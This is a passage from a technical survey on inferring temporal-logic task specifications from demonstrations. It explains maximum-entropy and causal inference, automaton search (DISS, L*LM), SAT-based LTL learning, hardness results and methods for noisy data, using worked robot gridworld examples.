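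Suppose nine of ten demonstrations satisfy each of two formulas. Random actions satisfy the first formula 10% of the time and the second 60%. The scores below are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Random rate | Score per demonstration | Score for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76 | 17.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln(1/4) = 0.23 | 2.3 |

The difference of 15.3 nats makes the first formula about 4.5 million times as probable as the second.

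The KL divergence does not indicate which of the two rates is higher. The negation of the first formula has an observed rate of 0.1 and a random rate of 0.9, and it also scores 1.76. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assign zero probability to any formula with p below q, assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Cuellar and colleagues took from this model the idea of testing their box-packing rules against random arrangements.

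### Why narrow formulas win

If every demonstration satisfies the formula, p is 1 and the score per demonstration is ln(1/q). A formula that random actions satisfy half the time scores 0.69 nats, one that they satisfy 1% of the time scores 4.6, and the formula "true" scores zero. Among formulas that fit all the data, the one that random actions are least likely to satisfy scores highest. Scobee and Sastry's constraint inference favours restrictive constraints for the same reason.

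*Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) describes the score as a generalisation of the "size principle" from research on how people learn concepts. Suppose someone picks four numbers between 1 and 100 and gets 4, 8, 16 and 64. They might come from the 50 even numbers or from the six even powers of two. Each example is 50/6 times as likely under the smaller set, so four examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800. The random rate similarly measures the size of a formula's set of traces, but weights each trace by its probability in the environment.

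A narrow formula can score highest even if it contradicts some of the data. A formula with a random rate of 0.1 that nine of ten demonstrations satisfy ties with a formula with a random rate of 0.17 that all ten satisfy. If the second formula is any easier to satisfy by chance, the first scores higher, and the model treats the tenth demonstration as a mistake. Baert's rule learner could not do this, because it counted every demonstrated action as permitted.

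The score does not penalize a formula for being too narrow. With four actions, ten steps and no randomness, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible traces. A formula that accepts exactly the five traces in the data has a random rate of about 0.000005 and scores 12.3 nats per demonstration, more than almost any sensible rule. The only way to avoid choosing such a formula is to leave it out of the list of candidates.

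### Skipping formulas by implication

Counting the demonstrations that satisfy a formula is quick, but finding the random rate is slow because it amounts to counting satisfying sequences of actions and outcomes. This counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The search therefore tries to compute as few random rates as possible.

If one formula implies another, every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so the stronger formula can't have the higher random rate. Take three formulas, each of which implies the next:

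- The robot never enters lava.
- The robot enters lava only while it is wet.
- True.

If all five demonstrations avoid the lava, the observed rate is 1 for each formula and the first formula has the lowest random rate. The first formula must therefore score at least as well as the others, so the program can ignore them without computing their random rates.

The program arranges the candidates in a graph with arrows from each formula to the weaker formulas it implies. It starts at "false", which no trace satisfies, and works towards "true". At each formula, it counts the demonstrations that satisfy it. The program skips a formula if one directly before it in the graph has the same count. Otherwise, it computes the random rate and keeps the formula if its score is the best so far.

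If the candidates formed a single chain, five demonstrations would allow only six counts, from zero to five. Six random rates would be enough for a chain of any length, and a binary search would find the first formula with each count. In practice, many formulas do not imply one another, so the graph branches and the program has to compute more rates.

### The wet robot

In the experiment, the robot already had the formula for recharging and avoiding lava, but not the rule that it had to dry off before recharging if it got wet. A human operator gave it five demonstrations of the whole task.

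Each candidate combined the known task with one additional formula, generated from the four tile colours by a small grammar. This formula began with "historically" or "once", followed by a simple condition or an if–then statement. After Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the trivially false candidates, 930 remained, including the rule that the robot may enter lava only while wet.

They used a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a set of Boolean constraints or shows that none exists, to work out which formulas imply which. This can be slow, but the result doesn't depend on the map, so it can serve any grid with the same colours. The search itself took about 95 seconds and computed 172 random rates, or 18% of the number that a brute-force search would need. Each took 0.4 seconds on average. The winning formula was the intended one:

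historically ( (yellow ∧ once blue) → (¬blue since brown) )

The printed grammar does not allow "once" inside a condition, so it cannot generate the rule in exactly this form. It can generate an equivalent that is easier to read:

historically ( (¬brown since blue) → ¬yellow )

The condition "¬brown since blue" means that the robot has been in water and has not dried off, so the formula forbids being on a charging tile while wet. The two versions agree as long as no tile is both blue and brown.

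An "and" was enough to join the new rule to the old task, and some routes satisfy both. Rewards are harder to combine, and they can also produce the wrong behavior when the map changes. In the same paper's example, an agent went through lava after one charging tile had disappeared. To see how this can happen, suppose a charging tile gives an invented reward of 10 and a lava tile −2, with the paper's discount of 0.69 per step.

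| Route | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Nearest charger, 3 steps, no lava | 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29 |
| Second charger, 4 steps, lava at step 2 | 10 × 0.69⁴ − 2 × 0.69² = 1.31 |
| Second charger, 8 steps around the lava | 10 × 0.69⁸ = 0.51 |

While the nearest charger exists, the agent takes the first route and appears to have learned to avoid lava. Without that charger, an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula takes the third route, which goes through the lava, because the second has no chance of success.

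This advantage requires enough time. If the episode ends after seven steps, no route can satisfy the formula, so every route earns 0 and the agent has no reason to avoid the lava. The comparison is also uneven, because the designers gave the robot the lava rule and it learned only the drying rule. The experiment is evidence that the method can add a missing rule to a known task, but it used only one grid and a candidate list that contained the answer.

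### Horizon, model and baseline

All demonstrations in this model have the same fixed length, and that length affects which formula wins. Suppose a random agent has a 5% chance of reaching a charger at each step and a separate 5% chance of entering lava. If every demonstration both recharges and avoids lava, the scores per demonstration are:

| Length of trace | "Once charger" | "Never lava" |
|---|---|---|
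| 10 steps | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 50 steps | 0.08 | 2.56 |

Over ten steps, a random agent is less likely to reach a charger than to stay out of lava, so the charger rule ranks higher. Over fifty steps, a random agent almost always reaches a charger but rarely stays out of lava. Recording for longer is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the two rules, even though the demonstrator wants the same things.

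Computing the random rate also requires a model of the environment, or at least a simulator. An error in either changes the scores. For instance, if the simulator leaves out a wind that blows away from the lava, avoiding lava looks harder than it is, and the rule scores too high.

Random actions are an odd standard for a purposeful agent. An efficient route never returns to the tile that the robot has just left, whereas a random agent in open space has only a 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, chance of avoiding this for ten steps. A formula that forbids turning back would therefore gain 2.6 nats per demonstration, even if the demonstrator only wanted to arrive and didn't mind turning back. The grammar in the experiment couldn't express this rule, because it had propositions only for colours. Baert and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that knows the goal but not the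 rules.

Some goals also cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable traces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of running as fast as possible, which is a matter of degree, and suggest replacing it with "win the race". If the agent might lose at any step, it has to hurry to make winning likely.

### Separating choices from luck

The model has a more basic fault in environments with randomness. It multiplies the probability of every satisfying trace by the same factor, even when the trace satisfies the formula through luck. Suppose a robot chooses once between a long route that always reaches the charger and a short route on which it slips into lava half the time. An agent that picks a route at random succeeds 75% of the time. We can fit both the original model and a corrected one to a demonstrator that succeeds 90% of the time.

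| Trace | Random agent | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route, reaches charger | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Short route, reaches charger | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Short route, slips into lava | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the original model, a robot on the short route avoids slipping with probability 3/4, although the environment fixes this probability at 1/2. The model reaches a success rate of 90% partly by inflating this probability. In the corrected model, the robot can only succeed more often by choosing the long route more often.

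*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made this correction using a principle that Brian Ziebart had developed for rewards. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on past states, a definition given in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the principle to large populations of agents. The original and causal models approximately agree when the environment is deterministic, because no outcomes are then left to chance.

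The causal model works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h be the history so far. A finished history has the value V(h) = λ if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Before that,

Q(h, a) = E[ V(h, a, s′) ]

V(h) = ln Σₐ exp Q(h, a)

π(a | h) = exp( Q(h, a) − V(h) )

The first line averages over the outcomes the environment might produce. The second is a smooth version of taking the best action, and the third gives the probability of each action. The parameter λ measures how reliably the demonstrator pursues the task. In the two-route example, Q is λ for the long route and λ/2 for the short one, so the robot takes the long route 80% of the time when λ = 2.77. The success rate rises with λ, so a binary search can find the value that matches the data.

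The number of histories makes the computation difficult. With four actions, two possible outcomes per action and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ histories, or about a billion. Most differences between them do not affect whether the formula is satisfied. Once the robot has entered lava, for example, all later choices lead to failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore merge histories that have the same future and skip decisions that cannot affect the result. They store what remains as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which each node tests one bit. Some bits encode the agent's actions, and others represent the environment's randomness as fair coin flips. A slip with probability 1/32, for instance, corresponds to five coins all landing tails.

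The program must still correct for skipped decisions. If four actions all lead to the value α, the second line of the calculation gives α + ln 4, so the program adds ln 4 for each such decision it skips. For a given environment and automaton, the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the episode.

### Learning from failed attempts

The causal model can recognise a task from a failed attempt. In one test, the only demonstration was of a robot that tried to reach a charger without touching lava but failed because of the wind. The causal model gave the intended formula more than three times the probability of either of its parts or "true". The original model ranked the intended formula last, below "true".

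This result follows from the equations. With the demonstrator's success rate fixed at 0.9, as in this test, the original model multiplies the probability of a failed trace by 0.1/(1 − q), where q is the formula's random rate. The factor is 0.2 when q is 0.5 and 0.11 when q is 0.1. A failure therefore counts more against a narrower formula, whatever the robot was doing when it failed. The causal model instead evaluates each action, so steering towards the charger is evidence for the task even if a gust of wind makes the attempt fail.

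The main test used an 8 × 8 grid, ten steps, a slip probability of 1/32 and six demonstrations of the wet-robot task. In one demonstration, the robot keeps slipping and runs out of time to dry off. The table compares eight formulas.

| Formula | Nodes in the diagram | Log likelihood compared with "true" |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
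| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three | 577 | 27 |

The full task scored highest, by 12 nats (a factor of about 160,000), despite the unlabelled failure. Each diagram took at most two seconds to build. A product recording the time step, position, action and automaton node would need 2,560 entries per automaton node.

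Under the original score, no formula could rank lower than "true", because KL divergence is never negative. Under the causal model, "avoid lava" scores −22, presumably because a robot that only had to avoid lava would keep well away from it and have no reason to head for a charger. A formula under this model therefore has to account for the individual moves as well as the result.

The person running the test still has to supply the candidate formulas. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only eight formulas and left open how to choose candidates and what prior probability to give each one.

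### Searching without a list

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address the choice of candidates with a method known as DISS. It searches over finite automata, of which there are infinitely many, and does not need to know in advance which past events matter. It looks for the automaton that minimises

U = size of the automaton + surprise of the demonstrations

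The size is the number of bits needed to describe the automaton. The surprise is −ln P(demonstrations | automaton) under the causal model. A larger automaton is preferred only if it lowers the surprise enough to offset its extra size, which reduces the risk of choosing a formula that memorises the data.

The search starts with no examples and repeats three steps:

1. A SAT-based program lists small automata that are consistent with the labelled examples collected so far, and the method picks one at random, favouring the smallest.
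2. A planner computes how an agent pursuing that task would behave, and the method looks for a point where the demonstrator surprisingly passed up an alternative.
3. The method invents a label for a path that takes the alternative and adds it to the examples.

Suppose the current automaton requires only recharging and avoiding lava. In one demonstration, the robot slips into water and then detours to a drying tile. Let λ be 10, and suppose that heading straight for the charger would succeed 95% of the time and the detour 85%. If the robot has no further choices to make, the two options have values of 9.5 and 8.5, so the model gives the detour a probability of 27%. DISS labels the direct path as a failure, so the next automaton has to reject it. The direct path's value then falls to 0, and the detour becomes almost certain.

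DISS can also make the opposite correction. If the demonstrator's action risks an outcome that the automaton rejects, DISS can label a path through that outcome as acceptable, which makes the action less surprising. To decide where a new label would help most, it uses the gradient of the surprise with respect to the value of departing from the demonstration at each point. Automata themselves have no gradients, so earlier searches had to list formulas or change them at random. Because an invented label may be wrong, DISS can also accept a worse automaton for a while and periodically return to one of the best found so far.

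Both tests used the same kind of grid, with a horizon of 15 steps. In the first, DISS received two complete demonstrations and searched all automata over the four colours. In the second, it received one unfinished demonstration and searched only automata that require recharging and avoiding lava. Both times it learned that the robot must dry off between water and a charger. The second search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds.

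| Method | Two demonstrations, whole task | One unfinished demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| DISS without the gradient | 764 s | 464 s |
| Listing automata by size | 617 s | 820 s |

Comparing the methods by running time favours DISS, because computing a planner for each new automaton takes most of the time and DISS tried fewer distinct automata than the other two methods. Comparing them by number of rounds is fairer, and DISS also found better automata than the others in the same number of rounds. The setup helped all three methods by deleting plain tiles from the examples and reducing repeated colours to one. This favours automata that don't count steps, which suits the task.

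DISS also needs every action to have a different effect. If two actions lead to the same place, the method may infer that the unchosen one leads to failure, and so label the demonstration itself a failure. The paper proposes treating actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

### Where the automata went wrong

The learned automata differed from the intended one in how they treated some sequences that the robot had almost no chance of producing on that grid within 15 steps, and many of them had exactly the same score. The method would also fail to learn a rule against lava on a grid without lava, as with the closed street that was on nobody's route. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation also studies the reverse problem of generating demonstrations that make a task easier to infer.

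One remedy is to look for several small automata that must all accept a trace, instead of one larger automaton. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) made this change to DISS, which then recovered the wet-robot task exactly in about the same time. The demonstrations were no more informative than before, but a task made of separate rules has a short description as separate automata, so the preference for short descriptions now favored the correct task. In another example, two small automata replaced a single one with nine nodes. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) has since changed the search to prefer decompositions with fewer nodes.

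Another remedy is to add a description in ordinary language. In *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads the description and answers yes, no or unsure to questions such as whether water followed by a charger is acceptable. The program itself then builds the automaton from these labels and those that DISS generates.

Without questions to the language model, this system is the same as DISS, and it reached its limit on rounds before finding an automaton that scored as well as the true one. With questions, it often succeeded, even when the description left out the drying rule. Letting the model answer "unsure" helped, because otherwise it guessed. Even with a full description, the system needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS, so the demonstrations still contributed something. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than current models, so the number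 of wrong answers is a poor guide to how such a system would perform today.

### Successors since 2025

Newer methods mostly change how the search works or what counts as noise. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) builds formulas with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidates, so no one has to supply templates. A reinforcement learning agent then tries to maximize task reward while obeying each formula. The method did better than existing ones on four tasks with temporal constraints, and what it learned carried over to a real robot putting pegs into shallow holes.

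Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* that the original maximum-entropy method tolerates noisy demonstrations but is slow because it has so many formulas to explore. They learn an automaton, with a probability on each transition, by merging nodes that the data do not distinguish. They apply safety rules supplied beforehand throughout the learning, so the automaton never accepts an unsafe trace. In their example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral.

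They treat the transition probabilities as the demonstrator's preferences, which brings back a problem that the causal model was meant to solve. If the shipwreck was closer in most demonstrations, the operator would usually have visited it first, and the automaton would record a preference for that order. The causal model could attribute the order to the map, because it accounts for how easy each option was.

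The methods so far also assume that the recorded trace is correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors and lost data. The method considers every version of each recorded trace that differs from it in at most k truth values, and looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one version of each trace. When the traces contained errors, the learned formulas were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods.

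The groups grow quickly with k. A trace with four propositions and ten steps has 41 possible versions for k = 1 and 821 for k = 2. The method also requires someone to label each trace as good or bad, which maximum-entropy inference does not. Because the formula has to fit only one version from each group, a good trace with a single step in lava remains compatible with "never lava" even at k = 1. The method treats that step as a sensor error, whereas the causal model can treat it as a slip, and neither allows for both possibilities.

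## Searching for temporal formulas with priors, optimality conditions and solvers

Maximum-entropy inference rules out the formula "true" by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. Without this comparison, "true" would be a perfect answer, because every trace satisfies it and no formula is simpler. Any other method that learns only from good traces needs another way to exclude it.

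### Good traces alone

A formula that accepts exactly the recorded traces is no more useful than "true", which accepts every trace. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, avoid both extremes. They look for a formula that accepts every recorded trace and has at most n subformulas, such that no other formula meeting these conditions accepts a strict subset of the traces it accepts.

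Suppose every recorded robot reached a charger and stayed out of lava. The learner then prefers "eventually charger" to "true" because "eventually charger" accepts fewer traces. The size limit keeps the learner from memorising the data, but it also restricts which formulas the learner can find. "Eventually charger and always not lava" has six subformulas, counting the two propositions and the whole formula, so a learner with a limit of five cannot return it, while a limit of twenty can let the learner fit accidental patterns in the data.

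More data does not remove the problem. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold, who showed that no method can be sure of identifying an arbitrary finite automaton from positive examples alone. Further positive examples will eventually rule out a guess that is too narrow, but they can never rule out one that is too broad.

Bad traces would provide the missing correction, but they are often too dangerous to collect. The alternative is to assume something about how the demonstrator behaves.

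### Counting skipped steps

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) also compares the demonstrator with a random agent, but it measures how badly each one breaks the rule. The violation cost of a trace is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete to make the trace satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. For the rule "always not lava" and a discount of 0.9, a robot that is in lava at steps 2 and 5 has a violation cost of 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.40, and one that stays in lava forever has a violation cost of 10. A reward of 1 for satisfying the rule and 0 for breaking it would be 0 for both robots.

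A formula's score is the demonstrator's cost minus the random agent's, so lower is better. The formula "true" scores zero because neither agent can violate it. The search also favors short formulas, and returns the formulas that no other candidate beats on both score and length.

To compute the random agent's cost, the program translates the formula into an automaton for infinite traces and builds the product MDP. At each step, the automaton can read the new labels or skip them at a cost of 1. Every candidate formula needs its own automaton and product. A genetic algorithm proposes the candidates by recombining and mutating formulas over 50 generations of 100 formulas each. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times for each test and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

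In the first test, an agent could try to reach a good state or not try, and trying worked 1% of the time. The demonstrator always tried, but in two of the three demonstrations it never succeeded. When the score used only the states the agent visited, 18 of the 20 runs returned "always false", which scored practically the same as the intended "always good". When the score used the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs found "always good". Like the causal version of maximum entropy, the action-based score distinguishes choices from luck.

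The second test involved a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery. Its rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean:

always ( (next vacuum) until roomClean )

The search generated this formula but never returned it. "Always eventually roomClean" is shorter and scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that "always roomClean", which all the runs also returned, describes the behaviour better than the real rule because it is simpler and produces the same trajectories. The two formulas are policy-equivalent here, so the demonstrations don't favour the longer one.

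The environment had only 77 states, yet the action-based search took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that an ordinary reward function could express both tasks, and that standard IRL would probably have found that function faster. The tests therefore show that the score works on very small problems, but they do not show that the method can learn a rule that needs memory.

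### A prior over templates

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, do without a model of the environment. They extend a method that they had published in 2018 and that learned from successful demonstrations only. Every candidate formula joins three kinds of clause with "and":

- always p, for a condition that must hold throughout
- if c then eventually w, for a subtask w that is required under condition c
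- if c then (¬w₂ until w₁), for a subtask w₁ that must come before w₂

In the main experiment, people set a dinner table. Their wrists had to stay away from a centrepiece, up to eight pieces had to reach their places, and the large plate had to come before the small plate, which had to come before the bowl. These requirements give one clause of the first kind, eight of the second and three of the third, because the large plate must also come before the bowl.

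A prior gives each formula a probability before any demonstration. To draw a formula from it, the program keeps each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. To set the order of the subtasks, it shuffles them and cuts the list into chains at random places. Only subtasks in the same chain have a fixed order relative to each other. Another version of the prior allows the order to branch like a tree.

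For the likelihood, Shah and colleagues assume that all 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses in a formula with N clauses are equally probable. A demonstration that satisfies two formulas is then 2 to the power of N₁ − N₂ times as likely under the one with N₁ clauses as under the one with N₂. For the dinner table, the full formula has twelve clauses, and a version without the order has nine. Each correct demonstration is therefore 8 times as likely under the full formula, and five together are 32,768 times as likely. A demonstration that violates a formula is strong evidence against it but does not rule it out.

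The program then draws 10,000 formulas with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves from formula to formula and visits the more probable ones more often. The result is a list of formulas with probabilities instead of a single formula.

This likelihood resembles the maximum-entropy score, but replaces the random rate with a probability of one half for each clause. This avoids the slow computation of random rates, but ignores how hard a clause is to satisfy. "The wrist never touches the ceiling" doubles the likelihood of every demonstration, just as "the large plate comes before the bowl" does. The ceiling rule would add almost nothing to the maximum-entropy score, because random movements would nearly always satisfy it too.

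Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting the table. With the prior based on chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree-shaped prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had followed this order in all but four demonstrations, presumably out of habit. Shah and colleagues point out that such extra rules make a task stricter than necessary but do not lead to incorrect behaviour.

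In a simulated navigation task, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the top five when some or none of the destinations had a fixed order. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. A competing method, TempLogIn, which searches through formulas in order of length, had not finished after 24 hours when allowed five clauses. The 2019 version also accepts labelled failures, and Shah and colleagues applied it to simulated air-combat exercises, with a mission commander's verdicts as labels.

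The templates make this speed possible but exclude many rules. An ordering clause stays satisfied once w₁ has happened, so it can require a robot to visit a drying tile before it first recharges, but not to dry off again each time it gets wet.

### What a detour reveals

The methods so far need someone to define the propositions. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) learns the formula together with the regions of space in which its propositions are true. It assumes that the demonstrator keeps some cost, such as path length, low while satisfying the formula, so if the demonstrator passes up a shorter path, that path must violate the formula.

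The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions make this precise. They are equations and inequalities that hold at a local optimum of a smooth problem with constraints, under mild technical assumptions. Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through one intermediate point (1, y), and its cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two steps, which is 2 + 2y². An unknown rule requires y to be at least θ. The conditions are

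4y − λ = 0

λ ≥ 0 and y ≥ θ

λ (θ − y) = 0

The multiplier λ measures how much the rule affects the path. The first line requires the rule's effect to balance the saving from a straighter path. The last line allows the rule to affect the path only where the path touches the rule's boundary. If the demonstration has y = 0.5, then λ = 2, so the path touches the boundary and θ must be 0.5. If the robot goes straight, then y = 0 and λ = 0, and any θ of 0 or less fits.

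When there are several propositions, the program must also determine which of them are true at each time step. Chou and colleagues write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. For slightly suboptimal demonstrations, the program minimises violations of the optimality conditions instead of enforcing them exactly.

The method finds the formula's structure by looking for counterexamples. In the paper's opening example, a robot arm prepares a drink by filling a cup, grasping it and delivering it. If the candidate formula requires only the delivery, a planner can find a more efficient trajectory that skips the filling. The demonstrator would then have had no reason to fill the cup, so the candidate must be too weak, and the next one has to reject the more efficient trajectory. The same test rules out "True" as a candidate formula.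 Like DISS, the method generates its own negative examples, so people don't have to demonstrate failures.

Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if one exists. When the formula's structure is known, the method can also identify points that certainly lie inside or outside a region. They tested it on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor, and it outperformed earlier methods that learn from good traces alone.

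These results depend on knowing how the robot moves, how many propositions there are, and what general form the cost takes. If a person takes a wide path around a table because the floor there is slippery, and the cost doesn't include slipperiness, the method would infer a boundary. It also can't detect a rule that never affected anyone's route, like the closed street, because the rule's multiplier is zero.

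### The smallest formula that separates good from bad

A learner given traces labeled good or bad doesn't need a model of the demonstrator. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) looks for the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Size is again the number of distinct subformulas. The example traces are infinite and repeating, but the method adapts easily to finite ones.

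Without the preference for small formulas, the problem has a trivial solution. For each pair of a good and a bad trace, write a formula that describes the first position where they differ, and join these formulas with "and" and "or". The result classifies the data perfectly but is unlikely to classify any other trace correctly.

Take two good traces and one bad one:

- Good trace 1: ∅, {key}, {door}
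- Good trace 2: {key}, ∅, {door}
- Bad trace: ∅, {door}, {key}

At size 1, the candidates are "key" and "door", each evaluated at the first position. Good trace 1 violates both. At size 2, "eventually key", "eventually door" and "not door" hold for all three traces, and the other candidates fail on at least one good trace. The first solutions, including "always eventually door", have size 3.

The program finds them by asking a SAT solver whether a formula of size 1 exists, then size 2, and so on. One group of Boolean variables specifies which proposition or operator each subformula has at its top, and another specifies which smaller subformulas it applies to. A third group records whether each subformula is true at each position of each trace. For "always eventually door", the third group has these values, with 1 for true:

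| Subformula | Good trace 1 | Good trace 2 | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| eventually door | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| always eventually door | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Constraints connect the rows according to the meaning of each operator. Two further constraints require the first entry of the bottom row to be 1 for good traces and 0 for bad ones. If the solver finds values that meet all the constraints, the program can construct the formula from them.

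On a finite trace, "always eventually door" means only that the robot ends at the door. A person would probably have meant "¬door until key", which has size 4. "Not next door" and "key or next key" also have size 3 and fit the data. Neider and Gavran's method does not rank the smallest formulas, but it can list several of them. A learner can also ask a teacher about a trace that satisfies only one of two candidate formulas, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

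Adding the bad trace ∅, ∅, {door} rules out the first two formulas, and adding the good trace ∅, ∅, {key}, {door} rules out "key or next key". No formula of size 3 or less then fits all the traces, and "¬door until key" is one of the smallest that do. As with the scenes of different sizes in the blocks world, the useful examples are those on which the candidate formulas disagree.

Neider and Gavran generated 192 data sets from common LTL patterns. The solver often ran out of time when a data set had more than about 2,000 time steps in total, so they developed a second method that runs the solver on small subsets and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. This method finished every data set, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the first method, although about 70% were no larger.

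They also used the solver to explain how a protocol for electing a leader can leave computers committed to different leaders. A leader without enough support cannot act, so this is not a bug in the protocol. From 20 runs in which the computers disagreed about the leader and 20 in which they agreed, the solver learned that they disagreed in exactly those runs where computer 1 committed to a leader before receiving any message from computer 2.

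Newer tools reach larger formulas. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, report that the leading earlier tool, Scarlet, was unreliable above size 15. Their tool, Bolt, first lists small formulas, usually up to about size 8, and stores the truth values of each one as a string of bits, so applying "next" only shifts the string by one place. If two formulas have the same bits on all the data, Bolt keeps only one. If none of the small formulas separates the traces, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has. On a benchmark of more than 15,000 tasks, Bolt was over 100 times faster than earlier tools in 70% of cases, and its formulas were at least as small in 98%.

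### What makes the search hard

No algorithm can find the smallest formula in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) proves this by turning the 3-SAT problem into a set of traces. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or".

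Take the clauses "x₁" and "¬x₁ ∨ x₂". The construction uses two propositions for each variable, such as x₁ for "x₁ is true" and x₁′ for "x₁ is false". It then sets up the following traces, each of which repeats one set of propositions forever:

| Trace | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₁′} | good | the formula must mention x₁ or x₁′ |
| {x₂, x₂′} | good | the formula must mention x₂ or x₂′ |
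| {x₁} | good | first clause |
| {x₁′, x₂} | good | second clause |
| ∅ | bad | rules out "true" |

The question is whether a formula of size 3 or less separates the traces. For m variables, the limit is 2m − 1, enough for one mention of each variable and the operators that connect them. Here "x₁ ∨ x₂" separates the traces, and it corresponds to making both variables true. "x₁′ ∨ x₂" fails on the third trace, just as making x₁ false fails the first clause. Formulas of other shapes can also separate such traces. Most of the proof shows that whenever one does, the clauses have a solution.

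Nothing changes over time in these traces, so the difficulty comes entirely from combining propositions. Temporal operators can also make the problem hard. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies formulas without negation or "until" and finds hard cases in which the traces use only two or three different symbols. The problem is NP-complete if the language includes "next" together with either "and" or "or", "eventually" together with "and", or "always" together with "or". Without any of these pairs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. With only "next" and "and", a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times as large as the smallest.

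Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, show that learning an LTL formula also takes polynomial time, and only logarithmic memory, if there is a fixed limit on the number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until". Operators that apply to one formula, such as "not", "next", "eventually" and "always", don't count toward the limit. The key-and-door task, "eventually (key ∧ eventually door) ∧ always ¬lava", needs only two joining operators. Without the limit, the problem is NP-complete whichever joining operators the language has.

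These results concern the worst case, and SAT solvers often do much better on real data. But the results explain why the practical methods all accept some limitation. Shah and colleagues restrict the formulas to templates, while Bolt and the decision trees don't guarantee the smallest formula.

### Traces with errors in them

A learner that must fit every trace will build any mistake in the data into its formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) replaces the SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as it can, so the formula may misclassify a certain share of the traces. This helps when a label is wrong. Fahim and colleagues' July 2026 method instead allows for errors inside a trace, up to a limit on the number of wrong truth values (the Hamming distance).

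They compared it with the MaxSAT method in ten tests. In each, they generated traces from a known formula and then changed some of the truth values. They also ran a modified MaxSAT method that, like their own, received a list of propositions the formula had to contain. The table gives five of the ten results.

| True formula | Modified MaxSAT | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| always ((hot ∧ occupied) → next AC) | always (AC → eventually occupied) | always (AC → occupied) |
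| always (x₁ → always x₀) | x₁ → always x₀ | always (x₁ → x₀) |
| eventually x₁ → (¬x₀ until x₁) | (x₀ → x₁) until x₁ | ¬x₀ until x₁ |
| always ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
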